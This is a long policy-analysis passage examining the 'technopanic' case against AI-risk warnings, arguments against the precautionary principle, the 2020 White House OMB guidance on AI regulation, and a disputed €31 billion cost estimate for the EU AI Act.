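Thierer and Andrea Castillo had made a similar case that year in a Mercatus Center filing to the White House, calling for "prudence, patience" and permissionless innovation. They expanded it with Raymond Russell in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), published in August 2017. The paper proposed that innovation should continue "unless a compelling case can be made" that an invention will do serious harm, and that any problems that developed could be addressed later.

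This rule assigns the burden of proof, and the history of false alarms is meant to justify it. It allows warnings in advance, but applying it requires an explanation of what would count as a compelling case about a machine that nobody has built. If only observed harm counts, no warning about a future system can succeed.

### The Abundance Institute's evidence

By 2024, ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed, and prominent researchers had signed public letters about extinction. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied Thierer's earlier definition of a technopanic to the alarm about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley was the Abundance Institute's director of public policy. The three accepted that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics were levelheaded. They objected to rhetoric designed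 to terrify people into stopping the technology.

They listed four signs of a technopanic: religious language about godlike machines, constant references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no discussion of those controls' drawbacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had written in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, wanted to put the AI revolution "in a deep freeze". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and suggested that activists vandalize the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI.

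Weiss-Blatt and colleagues explained this rhetoric mainly by incentives. They used the term "AI Panic Marketing" for companies' warnings that their products could end the world, because such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are. They used "Panic-as-a-Business" for the network of organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. One of the movement's main funders, Open Philanthropy, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to fight "rogue AI". Newspapers also gained readers. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that its feature on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best cases.

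Their evidence that the rhetoric changed public opinion is weaker. In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the human race rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll in February 2023, before both open letters and the essays that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues singled out. Pew's polling fits their timing better. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 percent. However, Pew asked about the growing use of AI, not extinction, and many people used a chatbot for the first time in those months.

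The paper also counted nearly 600 AI bills in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. Those bills are weak evidence of fear of extinction, because legislators had many other reasons to act. Among the paper's own examples, Italy suspended ChatGPT over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley's plans covered privacy and the protection of children. Britain is a better example of fear of extinction influencing policy. Two months after the technology investor Ian Hogarth called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI", the government chose him to lead its AI taskforce.

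### The argument, step by step

Put together, these documents support an argument with six steps:

1. New technologies regularly set off warnings of grave harm.
2. In past cases the harm mostly failed to arrive, and the fear faded as people got to know the technology.
3. Human bias, media incentives and interested advocates spread such warnings whether or not they are true.
4. Warnings of catastrophe from AI are spreading in the same way.
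5. So those warnings are probably exaggerated.
6. Laws written in a panic do lasting damage, so legislators should wait for evidence of actual harm.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that most of the harms people feared in the past never happened. Thierer illustrated his theory with alarms that he judged inflated, and Castro and McQuinn built theirs mainly on technologies that people now accept. A list of false alarms would look much the same whether 2, 20 or 60 of every 100 prominent warnings about technology proved right. To find the true share, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out. That sample would include warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

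*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents the argument in its barest form. It describes fear of AI as one more in a long line of scares that have all "proven to be wrong". The examples include a 1964 announcement of an age of famine and a pundit's 2019 forecast about the next pandemic. The forecast is an odd choice for a list of false alarms, whatever death toll the pundit predicted, because COVID-19 appeared within a year. The famine is also a poor example. A warning can look foolish afterward because people acted on it, and better crop varieties and more fertilizer did much to prevent the famine.

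The record is even less informative about extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predictions of the end of civilization, and places AI last. People can write such an essay only while civilization survives, so every author who looks back will find that all predictions of total destruction have failed, whether the danger was tiny or humanity was lucky.

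Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite one such case, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end before the century was out unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. They are right that the world survived without accepting his remedy, but they also call the danger of nuclear escalation "real". Although the episode is a good reason to distrust drastic remedies, it does not suggest that the fear behind them was a panic.

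A fair count might well show that most loud warnings about technology are exaggerated. That would be a sensible reason to begin with some doubt about AI catastrophe, but it would not settle the matter, because evidence about a particular technology can outweigh the general record of such warnings.

Explaining why people fear AI doesn't show that the danger is unreal. If newspapers print frightening stories whether or not they are true, the stories are weak evidence of danger, and a careful reader should discount them. But people can also profit from fear of a real danger, as companies that sell smoke alarms do. The reader still has to ask whether engineers can control very capable machines, and neither nostalgia nor the economics of journalism helps answer that question.

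The comparison between warnings about AI and the earlier scares is also doubtful. Several of Thierer's causes concern anxious parents and snobbish intellectuals, and they fit poorly with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research on which modern AI depends. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite both men as pioneers who "escalated their rhetoric". "It's not just fear-mongering," Hinton said. "It is a real risk we need to think about." In Thierer's best cases, by contrast, specialists calmed the fears. Researchers who studied teenagers on MySpace, for example, found that politicians had greatly overstated the danger from predators.

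The specialists who fear AI may be mistaken. Knowing how to build a system doesn't make them good at forecasting its effects on the world, and other specialists disagree with them. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, described those who promise to save humanity from AI as loud but "still a fringe group". However, disagreement among experts is a reason for uncertainty, and calling one side's fear a panic treats the dispute as settled.

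Exaggerated warnings are also a weak reason to wait for actual harm before legislating. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as a law made from fear. That history is serious, but frightened legislators can also pass modest laws, such as a duty to report accidents, and the case against internment does not apply to those. Like Atkinson's innovation principle, waiting fails when nobody can repair the harm afterward. Thierer's 2015 question about when to press the panic button matters most in those cases.

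### Documented exaggeration

The technopanic argument is stronger when its defenders catch someone exaggerating. Thierer's 2013 article gives a good example from child protection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children repeatedly valued the online trade in child pornography at $20 billion a year, and a *Wall Street Journal* columnist found that it had no evidence for the figure. Thierer acknowledged that the center did valuable work, and the example shows that sincere people with a real cause can exaggerate a threat.

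The Abundance paper's best evidence on AI comes from interviews that the researchers Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec conducted with early signatories of the March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Most of them did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warned about, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Journalists who treated the long list of names as a measure of belief in human extinction were therefore misled. The same objection does not work against the May 2023 letter, which Hinton and Bengio signed. That letter was a single sentence calling reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, so its signatories almost certainly knew they were endorsing a warning about extinction.

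The criticism of Hoel's essay is also fair, because he recommended imagining the worst to get people to act. Yudkowsky's proposals are extreme, but he seems to mean what he says. In a 2022 post he rated humanity's chances as close to hopeless, and a MIRI colleague described the post as an "entirely non-joking account" of his views. He may be badly wrong, but he isn't necessarily using fear as a tactic.

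Cramer and Thrall define threat inflation by comparison with a "disinterested analysis," so a critic who says that someone who warns about AI has inflated the threat needs an independent estimate of the risk. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues catalog the rhetoric and the money behind it, but they do not estimate the risk. Without an estimate, calling the fear a "technopanic" restates their belief that the danger is small and is not evidence for it.

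Critics also argue that fear of AI diverts attention. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told *Vice* that talk of extinction "takes the focus away from the actual harms being done, now". That could be true even if the risk of extinction were real, since legislators have limited time. False alarms should also worry the people who fear AI most, because the public may ignore a good warning after too many predicted dates have passed without disaster.

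Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected the alarm to lose its dominance. They reprinted the "AI panic cycle," a 2023 curve in which ITIF's Center for Data Innovation predicted that fear would fall as the public became familiar with AI. Two years later, Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, which is critical of AI warnings, still described a movement on the rise, presenting fear of AI as taking over from climate change in 2026.

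### Skepticism as a political tool

People who dismiss warnings about AI can have incentives, just as people who give the warnings can. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined how public doubt about superintelligence could serve ends other than a better understanding of the subject. He called doubt expressed for such ends politicized skepticism, and distinguished it from intellectual skepticism, which aims at that understanding. He acknowledged that one statement can serve both purposes.

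Baum's main precedent was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and that regulation was therefore premature. Fossil-fuel and chemical companies later used the same strategy. Baum thought it could work even better for superintelligence. The experts best placed to judge the risk are often the people building the technology, and many computer scientists were already skeptics for reasons of their own. Nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, so the uncertainty may last. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

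Baum also described political skepticism that has little to do with company profits. AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funders withdrew after inflated promises led to disappointment, and some may have played down superintelligence to protect the field. Atkinson's warning that doomsday talk would dry up research funding was similar, but he openly gave the loss of funding as a reason to stop such talk.

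In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicized skepticism. The skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and much of the discussion took place in academic journals in a constructive tone. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologized after publishing a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. A survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence had found only two that dismissed the risks. Baum added that companies might prefer to express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. Six years later, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues made a similar accusation, calling the practice "panic marketing".

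A think tank's paper urging legislators not to act on fear has a political purpose, so it is at least partly political in Baum's sense. An open letter demanding a pause is just as political. Having a political purpose doesn't make either one false. A critic who rejects the technopanic argument because of who benefits from it makes the same mistake as its defenders do when they explain fear of AI by the incentives behind it.

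Baum allowed that the skeptics might be right that superintelligence would never arrive or would prove harmless, and that even if it were dangerous, regulation could make matters worse. He treated much of the existing skepticism as honest, and his advice was partly for honest skeptics. He wrote that they should do the analysis before reaching a conclusion and consider declining speaking invitations from hosts who would use their doubts as a political tool.

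## The case against the precautionary principle and US federal guidance, 2017 to 2020

The technopanic argument gives legislators a reason to doubt warnings about AI, but not a way to handle a warning that may be right and that nobody can check yet. Thierer and ITIF addressed that problem by arguing against the precautionary principle, the view that a possible serious harm can justify restricting an activity before there is proof of harm. By 2020, White House officials were telling federal agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" to AI.

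### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under this version, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not assign the burden of proof to anyone, and it excludes measures that cost more than they are worth.

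In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists wrote a strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. It covered any threat of harm to health or the environment, left out cost, and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead. In 2002, Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth in the United States, went further and wanted governments to prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur. No inventor can meet that standard, which demands more certainty than criminal courts need to convict someone.

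The weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle lead to different AI laws. Under the weak version, a legislature could make developers test their systems for dangerous abilities even though experts disagree about the danger. Under the strong version, a developer would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

Thierer and ITIF argued mainly against the strong version. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) wrote that innovation is "guilty until proven innocent" under almost all varieties of the principle. This fairly describes the Wingspread Statement but not the Rio Declaration. Their objections could all be sound without refuting the weak version.

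### Permissionless innovation

Thierer set out his alternative in the book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. He wanted lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection to deal with most problems once a technology was in use. His 2022 essay applies the same argument to AI.

Much of the argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He observed that people can never act if they must first know how an action will turn out. He thought resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm, usually makes societies safer than trying to anticipate every danger does. In his view, people find faults by using things, and the knowledge and wealth they gain help them cope with the next problem.

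Thierer called this process the learning curve. He argued that a precautionary rule interrupts it, so society loses both the original product and the improvements that would have followed. He added that regulators who try to anticipate harm will still miss problems nobody foresaw. He quoted Wilbur Wright, who said that anyone looking for perfect safety should "sit on a fence and watch the birds."

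Wright's example also shows a limit of the argument. Trial and error works when the errors are small enough to survive and someone can use what was learned. Wright and his brother mostly risked their own lives, and after a crash other people could build a better airplane.

Thierer accepted this limit. He reserved the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". An unlikely catastrophe from AI could justify strict rules in advance if "or" means that any one of these properties is enough, but not if a harm must also be highly probable. Thierer's examples don't settle which he meant, because he accepted precaution for autonomous weapons and some uses of nuclear and chemical technology, where few people doubt that the danger is real.

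### ITIF's ten objections

Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied the argument to AI in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They criticized eleven policies, some enacted and some proposed. Four were bans on autonomous weapons, government use of facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and delivery robots. Three required permission in advance, including a proposal for a national board to review major algorithms. The other four imposed conditions, such as consent before a company scans a face or an explanation of an automated decision.

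Three of the ten objections concern development: precaution makes AI more expensive to build, reduces innovation and lowers quality. New York, for example, made companies pay for police escorts when they tested self-driving cars, and very few tested there. On quality, Castro and McLaughlin cited Deep Patient, a Mount Sinai Hospital system that learned to predict diseases from 700,000 patients' records. Its developers could check its accuracy but often could not explain a particular prediction. A rule that allowed only explainable systems might therefore leave doctors with worse ones. Critics pointed to a DeepMind system that marked the signs of disease it had found in an eye scan. Castro and McLaughlin replied that DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI companies, had needed almost two years to build it, and that most developers could not do the same.

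Two objections concern adoption and economic growth. Castro and McLaughlin argued that the European right to human review would cancel savings like those found in a test of contract review. Twenty lawyers took an average of 92 minutes to check five confidentiality agreements and were 85 percent accurate, while software from the company LawGeex took 26 seconds and was 94 percent accurate. But the right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on an individual, such as the refusal of a loan, so checking a company's contracts is a poor example.

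Critics of the precautionary principle argued that it would leave consumers with fewer choices, higher prices and worse service. In one documented case, Google blocked people in Illinois and Texas from an app that matched their faces with portraits in museums, because both states restricted the collection of biometric data. The loss was real, but a legislator might think it minor compared with the right to refuse a face scan. The Illinois law is also an odd example of precaution, since its supporters objected to companies taking the data without consent, whether or not further harm followed.

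Their last two objections were that the precautionary principle would reduce the social benefits of AI and weaken the national position of the United States. Police in Fort Worth, for example, used facial recognition and other AI tools to find victims of human trafficking. If the United States moved more slowly, it might fall behind China in military technology.

The ten objections overlap. If development becomes more expensive, companies adopt less AI, so productivity grows more slowly and prices stay higher. Several of the objections therefore describe the same loss at different stages. More importantly, none of the eleven policies was designed to keep a very capable AI system under human control, so their costs are weak evidence of whether rules to prevent a catastrophe would be worthwhile.

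Castro and McLaughlin conceded that the precautionary principle "makes sense" for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Their case therefore depended on AI being unlike nuclear power. They called Musk "completely wrong" about the danger but, like Atkinson in 2018, relied on quotations from skeptical experts, including a robotics executive who compared building Skynet to accidentally making a space station out of Legos.

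### The innovation principle and its European origin

Castro and McLaughlin recommended ITIF's innovation principle instead. Its premise is that most innovations are beneficial and carry modest, reversible risks. They still supported regulation where markets, courts and existing law would probably fail and where "the potential harms are more than minor".

That wording allows a government to act on a potential harm. Elsewhere in the report, however, they advised policymakers to wait and design remedies for problems "if they occur", and the two positions conflict when the problem is catastrophic.

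The phrase "innovation principle" was used earlier in Brussels. From 2013 the European Risk Forum, a group backed by large companies and now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, campaigned for such a principle in European lawmaking. It wanted officials to ensure that, for every proposal, "the impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". Critics saw this as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralize the precautionary principle. The European Commission adopted the phrase for a set of procedures to make legislation friendlier to innovation, and in 2018 it said it would apply them to any new rules on AI. The EU later passed the AI Act, so the European version of the principle evidently does not prevent extensive regulation.

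Atkinson was using the phrase by 2016, but for a different rule. Under the European procedure, officials should consider the effect on innovation before they regulate, while ITIF's principle creates a presumption against regulating early. ITIF may have borrowed the name from Brussels, but its reasoning is closer to Thierer's, and the 2019 report cites his book.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system would bring society a benefit of 10, in any unit, but has a probability *p* of also causing a harm of 1,000. A ban gives up the benefit and avoids the harm. Allowing the system has an expected value of 10 − 1,000*p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 percent.

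If the probability of harm is half a percent, the expected harm is 5 and government should allow the system. If it is 2 percent, the expected harm is 20 and government should not allow it. Demanding proof of safety would wrongly block the system in the first case. Ignoring every unproved harm would wrongly allow it in the second, as would reading Thierer's list as requiring high probability, since 2 percent is not a high probability.

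The break-even point also depends on the measure, so it makes little sense to ask whether precaution is justified without specifying one. For example, a testing rule that costs 1 and prevents a fifth of the harm is worthwhile whenever *p* is above half a percent.

**Irreversible harm.** Trial and error looks much better if people can repair the damage. Suppose engineers would notice the problem early and fix the system after a loss of 50, while keeping the benefit. The break-even probability would then rise to 20 percent, and the engineers would learn from the failure.

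If the harm is permanent, learning beforehand becomes more valuable. At a probability of 0.8 percent, just under the original threshold, immediate release is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, but tests during that year would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. Waiting then brings a benefit of 9 with a probability of 99.2 percent and nothing otherwise, so it is worth about 8.9. With these numbers, waiting is better than immediate release whenever *p* is above roughly 0.1 percent, a tenth of the original threshold. Even if the tests caught only half of dangerous systems, waiting at 0.8 percent would be worth about 5.

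Economists call the gain from waiting "option value" because waiting preserves the option to say no. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it in 1974 for wild land, which people can develop later but cannot easily restore once they have built on it.

Waiting has no such value if nobody learns anything. Delaying a year and then taking the same gamble loses 1 and leaves the risk unchanged. Wildavsky and Thierer doubted that people learn much about a technology without using it. If they are right about AI, a small supervised trial may be better than full release or delay, because it limits the damage while people learn. Many countries run such trials in "regulatory sandboxes". These suit a medical device better than a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list all the model's possible uses and copies of it can spread across borders.

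The numbers in the example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Human extinction is so great a harm that even a tiny probability of it could justify expensive measures, and nobody can reliably distinguish one chance in a million from one in a thousand. Calling the harm infinite makes the problem worse, because any possibility of catastrophe would then justify a ban, while any possibility that the ban itself leads to catastrophe, for example by delaying a defense against a pandemic, would justify lifting it.

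**Whether the two principles conflict.** Signal detection theory, a statistical method for acting on unclear evidence, shows how the weak forms fit together. A regulator can make two mistakes, banning a safe system or allowing a dangerous one. The regulator should compare the evidence with this cutoff:

*cutoff = odds that the system is safe × (cost of wrongly banning ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)*

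The regulator then compares how likely the evidence would be if the system were dangerous with how likely it would be if the system were safe, and restricts the system if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds the cutoff. In the example, a wrongful ban causes a loss of 10 and wrongful permission causes a loss of 990, the harm of 1,000 minus the benefit of 10. If the initial probability of danger is 1 percent, the odds of safety are 99 to 1 and the cutoff is 99 × 10/990 = 1. Evidence that points even slightly toward danger then justifies a ban. At an initial probability of 0.1 percent, the cutoff is about 10, so the regulator needs much stronger evidence. At 5 percent, it is about 0.2, so the regulator should ban the system unless the evidence is at least five times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

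A regulator can therefore follow both weak principles. When the cutoff is very low, it can follow weak precaution and act without waiting for better evidence. It can follow a weak innovation principle when the cutoff is very high, letting the technology proceed despite some doubt. The principles become incompatible when their supporters refuse to trade one kind of loss against the other at all. Castro and McLaughlin came close to refusing when they urged American policymakers to "thoroughly reject" precaution, although they made an exception for nuclear power.

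The formula cannot settle disagreements about its inputs. If the evidence does little to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, people will decide almost entirely by their initial beliefs and the losses they fear most, as they have in much of the argument over advanced AI.

### How many alarms were false?

Opponents of precaution often cite lists of past false alarms. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 alleged examples. They found only four in which a government took precautions that later proved unnecessary. One was the 1976 US vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease.

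Some of the other 84 warnings were about real risks, but the count does not show that all of them were right. In some cases scientists were still arguing, and in others government had never regulated the supposed danger. Hansen and Tickner also started from alarms that critics had already called false, so their result does not measure how often warnings in general come true. It does show that many of the critics' examples were poor, which weakens the historical step in the technopanic argument.

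Thierer would reply that the harms of caution are hard to see. A patient who dies because regulators delayed a treatment seldom appears in a study of false alarms, and nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a company that never opened. Castro and McLaughlin cited research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approving them. Any fair comparison should include these losses, but the benefits of successful precaution are also hard to see, because nobody can identify the people who would have become ill without it.

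### Castro before the Senate

Castro had made the argument to Congress before ITIF published its ten objections. In *Digital Decision-Making* (Castro 2017), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 December 2017, he urged legislators to reject the precautionary principle and "address risks as they arise", or let market forces do so. He wanted policies for particular industries instead of general AI laws, and penalties for companies that caused tangible harm.

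Castro argued that competition would often correct algorithmic bias. If one lender's algorithm wrongly refused creditworthy members of a minority, a rival could profit by lending to them. That can happen only if the rival can identify those borrowers and does not rely on similar data. Castro also said existing discrimination law would still apply.

He blamed fears of mass unemployment and extinction on confusion between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence. He said machines that fully mimic the human brain would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future. He thought the greater danger was that the United States would fall behind China. He called for a national strategy and asked that regulators look for rules that impeded commercial uses of AI.

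The senators were mostly concerned with other risks. According to the hearing's official record, *Digital Decision-Making* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2019), the chairman, Roger Wicker, opened with AI's economic promise but listed bias, privacy, jobs and human control as issues to address. Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat, said government should not buy or use AI that it could not explain, and announced a bill for an independent federal commission on AI. Both men spoke before Castro, so they were not responding to his testimony. Another witness, the computer scientist Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State University, also asked for a "light regulatory touch", so the idea was not limited to think tanks.

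### The budget office's guidance

In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major federal regulations, to tell agencies how to approach AI in the private sector. Russell Vought, then OMB's acting director, issued a draft in January 2020. The final memorandum, M-21-06, is dated 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election.

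The draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI to such an "impossibly high standard" that society cannot enjoy its benefits. The final version (Vought, 2020) kept this instruction and added a warning about America's lead in AI.

| Subject | ITIF report, February 2019 | OMB draft, January 2020 | OMB final, November 2020 |
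|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for AI | Requiring an "impeccable standard of perfection" amounts to a ban | Avoid an "impossibly high standard" | Same phrase, plus the risk to America's position as global leader |
| Basis for comparison | The human performance that AI would replace | The systems that AI would complement or replace | The same |
| New rules | Targeted remedies for specific problems | Only after an agency decides that federal regulation is necessary | The same, with praise for "narrowly tailored" rules on "specific and identifiable risks" |
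| General AI | The extinction warning is "nonsense" | Outside the guidance | Focus on narrow AI, without the explicit exclusion |

The resemblance is close, and ITIF published its report early enough to have influenced the draft, which appeared eleven months later. The report probably came too late to affect the executive order, which was issued a week after it. Castro also asked for a search for regulatory barriers, and the final memorandum similarly required agencies to consult outsiders and report the barriers they identified.

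Still, the match is more in ideas than in distinctive wording. OMB had its own tradition of opposing the precautionary principle. John Graham, who ran its regulatory review office under President George W. Bush, compared the principle to a unicorn in 2002. Vought also relied on a 1993 order in which President Clinton had already told agencies to weigh costs, benefits and incentives for innovation.

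Thierer himself emphasized this continuity. In *Trump's AI Framework & the Future of Emerging Tech Governance* (Thierer 2020), published the day after the draft's release, he praised the instruction on precaution but traced the approach to the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for internet commerce and to regulatory guidance from every administration since Reagan's. Thierer did not write the memorandum, so his account is not first-hand evidence of how it was drafted. But he had a reason to claim some credit for his own work, and he credited earlier administrations instead.

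The sentence on precaution was already in the draft, so the public comments cannot have been its source, but they show how the institutes reinforced one another. In its *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020), the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, praised the sentence and cited Castro, McLaughlin and Thierer in support. The forum allowed for regulation against "highly probable, real, irreversible, catastrophic harms", which makes Thierer's list read as if a harm must meet every condition on it.

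The Foundation for American Innovation's *White House AI Principles a Boon for American Innovation* (2020) also welcomed the draft, within ten days of its release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the country's largest business lobby, praised the administration's leadership on AI in its own filing. In *How The White House "Guidance For Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence" Invites Overregulation*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the warning against excessive precaution but feared that the guidance as a whole would encourage agencies to regulate.

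Opponents asked for much more. In a filing it summarized in March 2020 (EPIC 2020), the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked OMB to prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring", which gives each person a single general score, and to extend the guidance to the government's own use of AI. Vought left government use out of the final memorandum and did not include the prohibitions among its ten principles.

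ITIF and Thierer may have helped make "precautionary approach" a familiar phrase in the AI debate, but OMB would probably have issued similar guidance without them. The president had asked for fewer barriers, businesses wanted the same, and OMB had long preferred cost-benefit analysis.

Vought did not adopt ITIF's position in full. He told agencies to avoid the kind of precaution that demands near perfection, but also to consider how severe a failure would be and to decide which risks present "the possibility of unacceptable harm". An agency could follow both those instructions and the Rio version of the precautionary principle.

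The final memorandum warned agencies against too much precaution, but it also contained a version of the concern Russell had raised at ITIF's 2015 panel. In a technical appendix, Vought warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". For higher-risk systems, he told agencies to consider the available "capability control methods", a term Bostrom had used in his book *Superintelligence* for ways to limit what a powerful AI can do. The guidance concerned narrow AI, so it did not endorse fears about extinction.

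### What became of the guidance

Agencies had until 17 May 2021, almost four months after Trump left office, to publish plans for following the memorandum. On his first day as president, Joe Biden revoked two of the deregulatory orders that Vought had cited. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published the required plan.

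In March 2024, OMB issued a memorandum on how agencies themselves should use AI, a subject Vought had left out. It released its response to public comments on the draft, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), at the same time.

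## The 31 billion euro cost estimate for the EU AI Act

In its 2019 attack on the precautionary principle, ITIF described the costs of AI rules through individual examples. Two years later, its Center for Data Innovation estimated that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Such a total can lead people to argue about the size of the cost and overlook what the money would buy. The same estimate comes to about €14 a year for each EU resident, which is a less striking figure.

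The method had been used before. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, writes in *Innovation or irrelevance* that before earlier EU digital rules were even proposed publicly, a Google-funded report had estimated that they would cost €85 billion and eliminate two million jobs.

### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to regulate AI systems according to their risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and make companies tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most obligations applied to "high-risk" systems, which included AI safety components in products already subject to safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI for particular uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. Providers would need suitable training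 data, technical documentation, human oversight, tests of accuracy and robustness, and a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing and checking their products. They would also have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. The Commission was mainly concerned with discrimination and unsafe products, and hardly with losing control of advanced AI.

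### Rebuilding the €31 billion

The center released its estimate on 25 July 2021. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and "reduce AI investments by almost 20 percent". In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that the yearly cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025. A small business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 percent of its profits.

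Mueller took his main inputs from a study that the Commission had ordered from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated costs for an AI system worth €170,000. They estimated that meeting the Act's five main requirements would take about 343 hours of work a year at €32 an hour, or €10,977. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277, or 17.2 percent of the system's value.

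They also needed a forecast of AI investment, so they took a market research firm's global forecast and assumed that Europe's share was 22 percent. The table shows the amounts their figures imply, in billions of euros.

| Year | EU investment in AI | 17.2 percent of all of it | High-risk AI only, less work companies already do | The same, plus conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
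| 2022 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 2023 | 32.0 | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 7.9 | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| 2025 | 66.3 | 11.4 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Total | 182.0 | 31.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Mueller's €31 billion is the total of the third column, the cost if every AI system in Europe had to meet the high-risk requirements and no company already met any of them. His figure for 2025 is slightly lower than the study's €11.4 billion. He used the higher of the study's two growth forecasts, which Renda and colleagues thought more likely. With the lower forecast, the same multiplication gives €13.6 billion. The five years include 2021, when the Act was only a proposal.

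The fall of "almost 20 percent" in investment appears to be the 17 percent extra cost, rounded up, but a 17 percent increase in cost does not necessarily reduce investment by 17 percent. A company with a fixed budget could buy about 15 percent less AI, while another might pay the extra and a third might abandon its project. The predicted fall in investment also conflicts with the €31 billion estimate. If investment fell by a fifth, companies would have a fifth less AI to bring into compliance, and the total cost would be about €25 billion.

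### The correction

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, published on 24 September 2021, accused the center of recompiling the study's numbers in a misleading way. The main error was to apply the 17 percent to all AI investment, when Renda and colleagues had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. The table of contents of the Commission's impact assessment lists rules for all AI, "irrespective of the risk they pose", as a separate option. Mueller had in effect estimated the cost of that option rather than of the proposed law.

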